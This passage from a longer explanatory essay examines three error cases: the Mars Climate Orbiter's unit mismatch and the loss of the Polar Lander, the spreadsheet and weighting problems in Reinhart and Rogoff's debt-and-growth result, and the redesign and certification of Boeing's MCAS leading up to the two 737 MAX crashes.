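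Meanwhile, the spacecraft was sending the correct figures to Earth. Its onboard software used metric units and routinely calculated the velocity change from each firing. The navigators did not know this until long after launch, perhaps because they assumed that the craft was much like the Global Surveyor. The board thought that an early comparison of the onboard figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the error. Comparing them with the ground file might have been even more revealing, because the ratio would have been about 4.45 for each firing, and many engineers would have recognised that number.

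As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path from Doppler data alone, from distance measurements alone, and from both together. The Doppler-only results consistently put the craft closer to the planet than the others did, and the navigators never resolved the disagreement.

### The last eight days

On 15 September the orbiter made its fourth and last planned course correction, which should have brought it to 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest approach. Engineers considered 80 kilometres the lowest survivable altitude.

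| When | Altitude at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Target of the fourth correction | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine burn | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculated after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

An hour before the burn, the estimated altitude was 30 kilometres above the limit, but it had fallen by more than 100 kilometres in eight days. If the estimates had only been imprecise, they should have risen about as often as they fell. The steady fall suggested that an error was skewing them all in the same direction, so the true altitude could be even lower.

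The team had reserved a fifth correction for emergencies, and discussed using it shortly before the burn. Nobody had completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and there were no agreed criteria for using it. The command sequence already on board took priority, and it left no time to send up a new manoeuvre, carry it out and check the result. A change of plan might also have delayed the orbiter's final orbit until after the Polar Lander needed it as a relay. The project's Mars scientists were not fully involved in the decision. By the last hour it was probably too late anyway. The team would have had a better chance earlier in the week, when the estimates had dropped by at least 56 kilometres, but only if someone had prepared the manoeuvre in advance.

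The main engine started on schedule on 23 September. About four minutes later, the craft passed behind Mars and its signal disappeared, 49 seconds earlier than predicted. The signal never returned. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went into orbit around the Sun.

On 27 September the navigators asked the spacecraft engineers how they were modelling the firings. Two days later, the cause was clear. The anomaly had been open since April, so the error seems to have been fairly easy to find once both teams examined it together, although the loss of the spacecraft had also focused their attention.

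### One root cause and eight contributing causes

The board named a single root cause: the failure to use metric units in SM_FORCES. It was following NASA's draft rules for investigations, which defined a root cause as the first act or omission in the chain that policy, procedure or individual discipline could have controlled. By that definition, the root cause is the earliest controllable mistake, which may not be the most important one. Beside it the board set eight contributing causes:

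1. Nobody detected that the ground software was modelling the changes in velocity incorrectly.
2. The navigators were unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
3. The team did not carry out the fifth course correction.
4. Systems engineers, who are responsible for making the parts of a project work together, did not manage the move from development to operations adequately.
5. The project's teams communicated poorly with one another.
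6. Too few people worked on navigation.
7. Staff lacked training.
8. Verification and validation did not adequately cover the ground software.

Apart from the gaps in training, these factors mostly explain why nobody caught the error or recovered from it, not why somebody made it. Leveson complains that several inquiries into spacecraft accidents blamed software without closely examining why the developers made the mistake. The board's second report went somewhat further, describing the inexperience of the development team, which had no experienced specialists to guide it, as a key factor in the units error. This fits the developers' account, since a veteran might have recognised the number in the old equation. But it suggests providing mentors, who would have helped this team, rather than a clear comment in the Global Surveyor code, which would have helped anyone who worked on the code later.

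The interface specification was correct, but the developers and testers of SM_FORCES did not use it properly. The board could not establish whether anyone had independently verified the ground software. The project had not identified the program as mission-critical, so it did not receive the review that mission-critical software normally gets. The second report adds that tests of individual software modules and of the navigation calculations had both missed the error. A simple end-to-end test that ran a known firing through both programs and compared the result with a hand calculation would probably have caught it. Formal verification against the interface specification should also have exposed the error, though this method cannot catch errors in the specification itself.

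### Two spacecraft for the price of one

NASA ran the project under its "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy, building smaller spacecraft and launching them more often. JPL had historically run one to four flight projects at a time, but within three years it was running 10 to 15, and many of its experienced managers had retired.

Investigators compared the project's budget with that of Mars Pathfinder, which put a small rover on Mars in 1997. According to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), Pathfinder cost $196 million to develop, while the Climate Orbiter and the Polar Lander together cost $188 million and carried about three times as much science. The two projects spent almost the same on the spacecraft, but spending on project management fell from $11 million to $5 million, and on mission engineering and preparations for operations from $10 million to $6 million.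 The team estimated that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. The launch date, cost, rocket and scientific goals were all fixed, so the managers could meet their targets only by taking more risk.

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) traces part of the problem to a misunderstanding between JPL and NASA headquarters. Headquarters set objectives and limits that JPL's managers took as orders they could not question. JPL wanted to make a good impression on its customer and did not press its concerns about risk, which headquarters took as agreement.

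In practice, the orbiter had one navigator, supported by a team leader. Their colleagues in operations were running three or four spacecraft at once, including the Global Surveyor, which had developed problems. None of the navigators who had worked on the orbiter's development moved to operations with it. Their replacements arrived shortly before launch and had not taken part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software. The operations project also had no systems engineer and no mission assurance manager, who would have been responsible for making sure that the thruster file met its specification. The independent team found that many important engineering tasks fell to a single person, so colleagues could not check one another's work as they normally would. JPL's Tom Gavin, quoted in a later NASA case study, said it was unfair to rely on any one person.

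Lack of money therefore made it less likely that anyone would find the error, but it was not the whole explanation. Pathfinder had succeeded under the same policy, and the independent team still considered the policy effective when properly applied, although it had compared only six missions, three of which failed, and they differed in many ways besides their budgets. Some of the missed checks, such as filing a formal report or comparing a few firings with the onboard figures, would also have cost very little, but staff needed time and some knowledge of the spacecraft to see that they were worth doing. Past success also contributed, as JPL had been navigating spacecraft between planets for 30 years and the board found a widespread perception that "Orbiting Mars is routine."

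The label "honest error" fits this case better than it fits the Therac-25. The investigators described poor communication and weak management but did not report that anyone had hidden the anomalies. According to the Los Angeles Times, NASA officials declined to blame Lockheed Martin alone. Even so, when the board examined the Polar Lander project a few weeks after the loss, it found that team members had become defensive and were communicating less well as a result.

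### The lander's touchdown sensors

Engineers corrected the small-forces software for the Polar Lander, which reached Mars on the right course on 3 December 1999 but was never heard from again. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause of its loss remains uncertain. Tests showed that the sensors that detected the ground could give a brief false signal when the lander's legs unfolded. The software probably treated that signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

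Leveson reports that engineers already knew about the false signals, but the software requirements did not specifically describe them, so the programmers did not account for them. A test of the complete system could have revealed the problem, but a design error had left the sensors wired incorrectly, and the testers did not repeat the test after the wiring was corrected. The board that investigated the orbiter had reviewed the lander in October, explicitly to prevent a second loss. It raised concerns about cold thrusters, unfinished tests and unclear responsibilities, but not about the touchdown sensors. The lander's software probably met its incomplete requirements, so applying the obvious lesson of the first loss and checking the code against them would not have prevented the second.

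## Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation, which readers could not rerun

The Mars navigators could have found the unit error by comparing two sets of figures that their project already held. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their data online, but not the calculation that produced their famous result about government debt. For three years, economists who doubted the result had no similar way to check it.

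### Growth above and below 90%

Many governments borrowed heavily after the financial crisis of 2007–09, and economists disagreed about how much harm the debt would do. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) studied this question using new historical data on 44 countries. Their best-known result concerns 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. They sorted each country's years into four groups by public debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Then they compared GDP growth across the groups.

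| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth | Median growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 1.6% |

In Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation, average growth was roughly 3–4% when debt was below 90% of GDP and about zero above that level. Median growth, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, fell much less.

The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, but in its annual issue of conference papers, which did not go through normal peer review. William Johnson, who edited that issue, explained in Business Insider India's *Famous Reinhart-Rogoff Debt Paper Did Not Go Through The Normal Refereeing Process* (2013) that the American Economic Association's president-elect had chosen the papers with the help of a committee. Few readers would have known this. The Scholarly Kitchen (2013),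 a blog about academic publishing, pointed out that people generally assume a journal's contents are peer-reviewed.

Johnson doubted that ordinary referees would have caught the error anyway. Romero (2014) similarly writes in *When Economists Make Mistakes* that peer review is not necessarily meant to catch simple data errors. The journal had required data and programs for full articles since 2005, but only after accepting the article. According to a presentation from the statistics institute NISS (2008), referees did not receive the data or programs.

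### Three problems in one average

In 2013 Herndon, Ash and Pollin, three economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, recalculated average growth in the highest-debt group and got 2.2%. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth* traced the gap of 2.3 percentage points from Reinhart and Rogoff's figure to three main problems.

One error was in a spreadsheet formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries alphabetically. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already excluded the high-debt years of Australia and Canada, so the error removed only Belgium from the highest-debt group. Belgium had spent 25 years in that group, more than any other country, with average growth of 2.6%. Without those years, the formula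 used 71 of the 96 observations above 90% that Reinhart and Rogoff reported.

The second problem was that Reinhart and Rogoff left out 1946–50 for Australia and Canada and 1946–49 for New Zealand, when all three countries had very high debt. Growth in those years averaged 3.8% in Australia and 3.0% in Canada. In New Zealand it was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and then 10.8%. The only high-debt year left for New Zealand was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. They kept the same period for the United States, whose economy shrank by an average of 2.0% a year as it demobilised.

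The third problem was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's years and then averaged the countries, so a country with a single year in the group counted as much as one with 19. The United Kingdom had debt above 90% of GDP for 19 years and grew by an average of 2.4% a year. Suppose the group had contained only the United Kingdom and New Zealand:

| Years used for New Zealand | Each country counts equally | Each year counts equally |
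|---|---|---|
| 1951 only (−7.6%) | (−7.6 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = −2.6% | (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) ÷ 20 = 1.9% |
| All five years (average 2.6%) | (2.6 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 2.5% | (5 × 2.6 + 19 × 2.4) ÷ 24 = 2.4% |

With all of New Zealand's years included, the two methods give almost the same result. Equal weighting seriously distorts it only when a country has very few years in the group and those years are unusual.

In the real calculation seven countries remained, so New Zealand's one bad year made up a seventh of the result. Someone had also copied its growth rate into the summary sheet as −7.9% instead of −7.6%, which took off another 0.1 points. Herndon and colleagues calculated the average with each combination of problems:

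| Problems included | Average growth above 90% | Shortfall from 2.2% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 1.9% | 0.3 |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% | 0.3 |
| Weighting only | 1.9% | 0.3 |
| Formula and excluded years | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| Formula and weighting | 1.4% | 0.8 |
| Excluded years and weighting | 0.3% | 1.9 |
| All three | 0.0% | 2.2 |
| All three and the copying mistake | −0.1% | 2.3 |

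Each problem alone explains about 13% of the gap, but the excluded years and the weighting together explain 1.9 points, more than 80% of it. If the effects simply added up, all three problems together would explain only 0.9 points.

Reinhart and Rogoff would still have reported growth close to zero if they had corrected only the spreadsheet formula. The case is nevertheless famous as an Excel error, and the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* implies that the spreadsheet slip alone produced the −0.1%.

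### Three years of waiting and eleven days of work

Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, had set out to reproduce the result for a term paper. Reinhart and Rogoff's website offered historical figures for debt and growth, with full references to the sources. But the files did not show which series and years Reinhart and Rogoff had used in their paper, or how they had averaged the figures.

Herndon repeatedly failed to reproduce the published figures from the posted data. In their first working paper, he and his colleagues wrote that these early results closely resembled the ones they eventually presented as correct. So he had roughly the right answer from the start but could not show that it was right. Robert Pollin, one of his professors, assumed that Herndon had made a mistake, as students usually have when they fail to reproduce the work of two eminent economists. It took Herndon about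 a month to convince him otherwise.

Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet when the critics asked for it in April 2013. It arrived on 4 April, and the critique was online on 15 April.

A note in the 2010 paper offered further details on request. At least one reader, the economist Dean Baker, wrote to Reinhart for the data that year and got no answer. In a later addendum to *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) confirmed this and explained that Reinhart had found the email insulting. He also argued that the association did not require data for conference papers at the time, and that theirs was one of only a handful of papers in the issue with any data posted. That is a fair defence against the charge of secrecy, but the posted data only allowed readers to make a new calculation, and they needed the spreadsheet to check the original.

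One trace of the slip was visible in the 2010 paper, in a table of individual countries covering up to two centuries. For 14 of them, the table gives average growth when debt was above 90% of GDP. Those 14 figures average 2.0%, but the average printed below them is 1.7%, which is the result without Australia, Belgium and Canada. The low-debt column has the same fault. Its 20 figures average about 3.55%, but the table gives 3.7%. A referee could have found the discrepancy with a calculator and asked for the spreadsheet, although few referees add up columns.

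Reinhart and Rogoff missed the error at first. *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* stated that this table did not have the same issues. In May 2013 they published a formal correction, *Errata*, which acknowledged that the slip affected the long sample too.

The critics, Herndon and colleagues, posted their own data and code. In a note listing the countries that the formula had left out, they forgot Belgium, the only one whose exclusion from the formula affected the headline figure. According to the publication record, they corrected the note two days after their paper appeared. The American Economic Association's *Editors* page now lists a data editor for the conference papers.

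### Which problems were honest errors

The mistake in the formula was plainly honest. Nobody trying to bias a result would drop countries in alphabetical order, and Herndon and colleagues call the omission random. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake within a day and called it "a significant lapse on our part". The miscopied growth rate looks like an equally honest mistake.

The excluded years are harder to classify. Reinhart and Rogoff objected strongly to the word "selective". They said they had only just added the early New Zealand figures and had not yet checked their quality. In the correction, they attributed the absence of 1948 and 1949 to another coding slip. They also found that historians' estimates differ on when New Zealand's postwar boom and bust happened, because official GDP statistics begin only in 1955. Their corrected figure for average growth at debt above 90% of GDP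 was 1.0% with their original series and 2.0% with a rival series.

Reinhart and Rogoff's omission of some Spanish data is evidence against deliberate cherry-picking. They also left out Spanish growth for 1959–80, because their sources conflicted. Spain had little debt in those years and grew quickly, so including them would have raised growth in the lowest-debt group by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points and made high debt look worse by comparison. Leaving out doubtful data can be reasonable if readers are told, but Reinhart and Rogoff did not disclose the missing postwar years and, according to Herndon and colleagues, never explained why they kept the American figures for the same years.

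The weighting is a disputed choice, not an error. Reinhart and Rogoff did not want Greece, with its 19 years of high debt, to dominate the result. Herndon and colleagues partly agree, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 consecutive years contain less than 19 times as much information as one. *Reinhart and Rogoff defend themselves* (2013), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, also does not accept all of the critics' methodological points. With the complete data, the choice moves the average by only 0.3 points, so either method would have been defensible. Reinhart and Rogoff's real failure was that they apparently did not try both, which would have shown them that their most striking number depended on a single year in New Zealand.

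Weighting countries equally also distorted the results for the longer period. Norway had debt between 60% and 90% of GDP for one year, 1946, when its economy grew by 10.2% as it recovered from occupation. That year counted as much as Spain's 47 years in the same group. This raised the group's average growth and made the drop in growth above 90% look steeper. When Herndon and colleagues corrected the errors and counted each year equally, the drop shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 0.4.

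Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had always preferred the median, which was much less alarming. There is some support for this in the paper's opening paragraph, which puts the median first, as does the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary for a wider audience, *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010). But the same errors had affected the medians. In Reinhart and Rogoff's own correction, median growth was 2.9% in the group just below 90%, and either 2.5% or 1.9% above 90%, depending on the New Zealand series. Of those last two figures, the critics quote only the 2.5%, which suits their case.

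One test in the American guidance on research misconduct is whether errors favour the researchers' hypothesis. All the problems that Herndon and colleagues found in "Growth in a Time of Debt" did, because they lowered the calculated growth in the highest-debt group. But selective rechecking could explain this without any intent to deceive, since Reinhart and Rogoff would probably have quickly found an error that put growth at 6%.

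### How common spreadsheet errors are

Slips like this one are very common. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets on their own, and an average of 3.9% of cells contained errors. Most results in a spreadsheet depend on many cells. If each cell independently has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among 20 cells is 1 − 0.961²⁰, or about 55%. For 100 cells it is 98%.

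Errors are also common in spreadsheets in actual use. Four audits published between 1997 and 2000 found them in 49 of 54 spreadsheets. A later average across published audits put the share at 94%, although an older set of a dozen studies averaged 46%. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* warns against applying laboratory error rates uncritically to working spreadsheets, because the conditions differ. Audits can also find errors that don't affect any decision.

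When Reinhart and Rogoff checked every cell for their correction, they found a few blank ones that should have contained numbers, which had shifted some results by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The spreadsheet therefore had at least three kinds of mistake besides the famous formula error: the blank cells, the miscopied growth rate and New Zealand's missing data for 1948 and 1949. None of these would have stopped the spreadsheet from producing a plausible number.

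### What the paper did to policy

Politicians used the result. Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, cited it as his only evidence on the economic consequences of high debt in his 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed. The British chancellor George Osborne and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, often cited it too. Reinhart testified before the Senate and House budget committees. The economist Paul Krugman thought the paper might have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier paper. Pollin describes it as an important intellectual support for austerity, meaning cuts in public spending to reduce government deficits.

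But Ryan's plan said the study "confirms this common-sense conclusion", which suggests that he had already decided on the cuts. The plan also called the evidence conclusive, which Reinhart and Rogoff had not done. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics (2013)*, they said that they had never advised Ryan and that President Obama's economic advisers had also drawn on their work. They had recommended writing down some debts instead of relying on austerity alone. However, they had also warned publicly about the threshold. Equitable Growth's *The Need for a Reformation of Authority and Hierarchy Among Economists* quotes Rogoff describing debt of 90% of GDP as a long-term drag on growth that often lasts two decades or more.

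The correct figure would have weakened the case for urgent cuts without destroying it. Herndon and colleagues also found slower growth when debt was above 90% of GDP, averaging 2.2% a year compared with 3.2% in the next group down. Reinhart and Rogoff pointed out that periods of such high debt last 23 years on average, so losing one percentage point of growth a year would leave an economy far smaller than it might have been. That argument assumes that debt slows growth, but a recession also raises debt, because it reduces tax revenue and forces governments to borrow more.

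Herndon and colleagues found no sharp drop in growth when debt passed 90% of GDP. When they divided the group above that line, growth averaged 2.4% with debt between 90% and 120% of GDP, and 1.6% with debt above 120%. Reinhart and Rogoff had written in August 2010 that growth would not suddenly fall as a country crossed the 90% line, and they compared the threshold to a speed limit. If growth declines gradually as debt rises, a government has much less reason to cut spending before its debt reaches a particular level.

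By then Reinhart and Rogoff had already published better estimates in a longer 2012 study with Vincent Reinhart, which used data back to 1800 and found average growth of 2.3% when debt was above the threshold. Rogoff says that this study had long since replaced the 2010 paper in academic and policy research. But nobody had corrected the 2010 paper, and Ryan was still citing it in 2013. Later studies by other economists, often with different data and methods, have mostly found that high debt goes with slower growth, though some have found no robust relationship. These studies test the broader claim, but they could not have revealed the faulty formula.

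The best evidence that the error changed policy would be a government that altered its spending plans after the figure changed from −0.1% to 2.2%, but neither side in the dispute names one.

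## Boeing's MCAS, which grew after it was assessed

MCAS, the software that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, became more dangerous during development, whereas Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation was wrong from the start. Boeing made the software much more powerful a year before US regulators approved the aircraft, and some of the people responsible for the approval never learned of the change.

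The most detailed public account of how the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software was developed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American-built aircraft are safe to fly.

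### A software answer to larger engines

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a design from 1967. But the 737 sat so low that its existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches (43 centimetres), so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward.

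This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing lift, and the aircraft starts to fall. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle of attack pitched the nose up further. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled back, although the rules call for a smooth force. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

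MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer with switches so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, pilots cannot make up for it with the elevator.

In the version that airlines flew, MCAS worked like this:

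1. It ran only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up.
2. It read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had two, one on each side of the nose, and MCAS alternated between them from flight to flight.
3. If the reading was too high, it moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down.
4. If the pilots used their trim switches, it stopped and reset.
5. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, it started again.

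With a working sensor, the last step would rarely matter, because the reading would drop as the nose came down. But if the sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS would activate again after each correction by the pilots. If it moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots trimmed back only 1.5 degrees, the stabilizer would end each cycle one degree further out of position.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

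| | Original design | After the redesign of March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | High | High and low |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and high G-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing originally intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that are rare in airline flights. The system would activate only if the angle of attack and the G-force, the load people feel in a tight turn, both exceeded set limits. So a faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone could not have triggered it in ordinary flight.

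Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to deal with this. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without unusual G-force, so the engineers removed the G-force condition for activating MCAS. The stabilizer also has less effect when the aircraft flies slowly, so they let MCAS move it about four times as far. Each change made sense for the new purpose, but together they allowed one faulty sensor to push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off, when pilots have little height in which to recover.

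Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, had limited power and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the column. Like AECL, which reused software on the Therac-25 without the hardware that had made it safe, Boeing reused the idea of MCAS on the 737 MAX without these safeguards.

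The MAX programme's leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, told the House committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He was responsible for the aircraft's design, testing and certification, but no engineers reported directly to him.

### Hazard classes and the four-second assumption

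Aircraft engineers put each possible failure into a class according to how much harm it could do. The class determines how unlikely they have to make it. By convention, the limits are roughly these:

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
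| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

In its assessment, Boeing did not rate a false activation of MCAS as severe enough to require a second sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on just one. Angle-of-attack sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges sometimes hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

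The rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would treat a false activation like a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which the trim motor moves the stabilizer without a command, and would respond within about four seconds. FAA guidance included a similar assumption about runaway stabilizers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators that examined the certification in 2019, found no studies to support the guidance on pilots' reaction times.

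In Boeing's simulator tests in 2012, one of its test pilots reacted in about four seconds, helped by good teamwork. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who described the tests asked whether Boeing should class the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". In internal documents, Boeing instead classed it as hazardous, provided that pilots had training to recognise a runaway stabilizer and worked as a team. The documents described a four-second reaction as "typical", though that was the faster pilot's time if the tests involved only these two.

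Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, in almost the same words before and after the redesign. Boeing also revised its hazard assessment after making MCAS more powerful, according to a report in the newspaper The Columbian on a government timeline of the certification. The revised assessment again classed a reaction slower than ten seconds as catastrophic, and Boeing again assumed that pilots would need only four seconds.

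The simulator tests were also easier than a real emergency. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can trigger a stall warning and cause incorrect airspeed and altitude readings, so pilots face several apparent problems at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all these warnings together.

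After the crashes, a whistleblower timed three crews in a simulator of the previous 737 model, which lacked MCAS. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabilizer, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered the aircraft. The test was small and informal, but even the fastest crew took almost twice as long as Boeing had assumed.

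### The questions Boeing's engineers asked

Several Boeing engineers noticed the weaknesses before the MAX carried any passengers. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim the aircraft at low speed. Another engineer then asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

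Another colleague did not consider the repeated activation a safety problem, although he noted that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Both crashes later unfolded much as he described. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June concluded that other systems would react to a faulty sensor, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that it needed no redesign for this problem.

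Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. That is true only if the pilots completely undo each activation before the next, because any shortfall adds to the last.

The mistakes in these exchanges look honest. Engineers asked good questions, and colleagues gave confident answers that they apparently believed. But nobody seems to have checked those answers by flying a simulator with the sensor stuck on a high reading, which would probably have shown that MCAS did not shut down.

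### How the change got past the FAA

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives act on the FAA's behalf, although Boeing pays them. In late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 it had delegated all of them.

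Boeing had decided early to present MCAS as a modest change. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that calling it a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature that also moves the stabilizer. An authorized representative approved the plan. The description was technically accurate, but it suited one of Boeing's main commercial goals, which was to let pilots of older 737s fly the MAX without simulator training.

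It also made close scrutiny less likely. According to The Columbian's account of the inspector general's later findings, the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. The FAA and Boeing worked through 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, but none dealt specifically with MCAS. The regulators' panel thought one on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

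A few hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

The FAA had originally kept the stabilizer's safety analysis for its own review. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's analysis and delegated the approval. The FAA engineer who recommended this did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. A month later, the FAA rejected another MCAS-related safety analysis because it needed corrections, but at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version.

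The FAA's test pilots had learned of the change during the final months of certification, but the engineers assessing the system had not. The Nation's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* says that some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker software because Boeing was still updating it.

Boeing did not submit its revised hazard assessment to the FAA, and was not required to. It also withheld an analysis that rated a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but too unlikely to be a concern. At least four authorized representatives wrote, approved or received documents containing the ten-second result, and the House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In an earlier survey, many Boeing engineers doing certification work for the FAA said managers put undue pressure on them.

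Delegation was only part of the problem. FAA managers overruled at least 18 of the agency's own officials, 13 of them technical experts, who thought the MAX's rudder cable needed better protection from engine debris. Keeping a review inside the FAA would therefore have helped only if managers had been willing to act on its findings.

### Two crashes in five months

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read too high. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays were wrong. After the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It activated more than 20 times in about six minutes while they tried to bring the nose back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

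MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, and that crew landed safely, so the failure was survivable. But investigators later found in a simulator that if pilots did nothing to counter MCAS, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations.

On 6 November Boeing sent pilots a bulletin about the hazard, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information. Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020) says Canada was then the only country to require new procedures and additional training for crews.

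In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. Several of its engineers said they had never had a full picture of how the system worked. A draft of the review, dated 8 February, found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no violations of the rules. Boeing still maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the training manuals. While Boeing worked on a software fix, airlines kept flying the MAX, and their pilots remained the main protection against another faulty sensor.

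On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor again gave a false high reading, and MCAS activated four times. The crew cut power to the stabilizer's motor, as the directive instructed, but they could not move the stabilizer back by hand and apparently turned the power on again. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, and every other major aviation authority did so that day or earlier.

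The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

### Misunderstanding or concealment

The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed the certification twice. In its 2020 report, it compiled the timeline that The Columbian reported on. In its 2021 report, it concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

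The House committee was harsher, finding that Boeing had intentionally tried to keep MCAS from being treated as a new function and had withheld the ten-second test result from the FAA, airlines and pilots. But it also wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals and withheld the test data to deceive anyone or out of poor judgement. The committee's findings are compatible with the inspector general's, which mainly described what the FAA failed to understand, while the committee looked more closely at why.

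Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS. Its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to regulators and customers and called it new. They had told the FAA that it now worked at low speed, and FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence. But this defence does not explain why the FAA never received the ten-second result.

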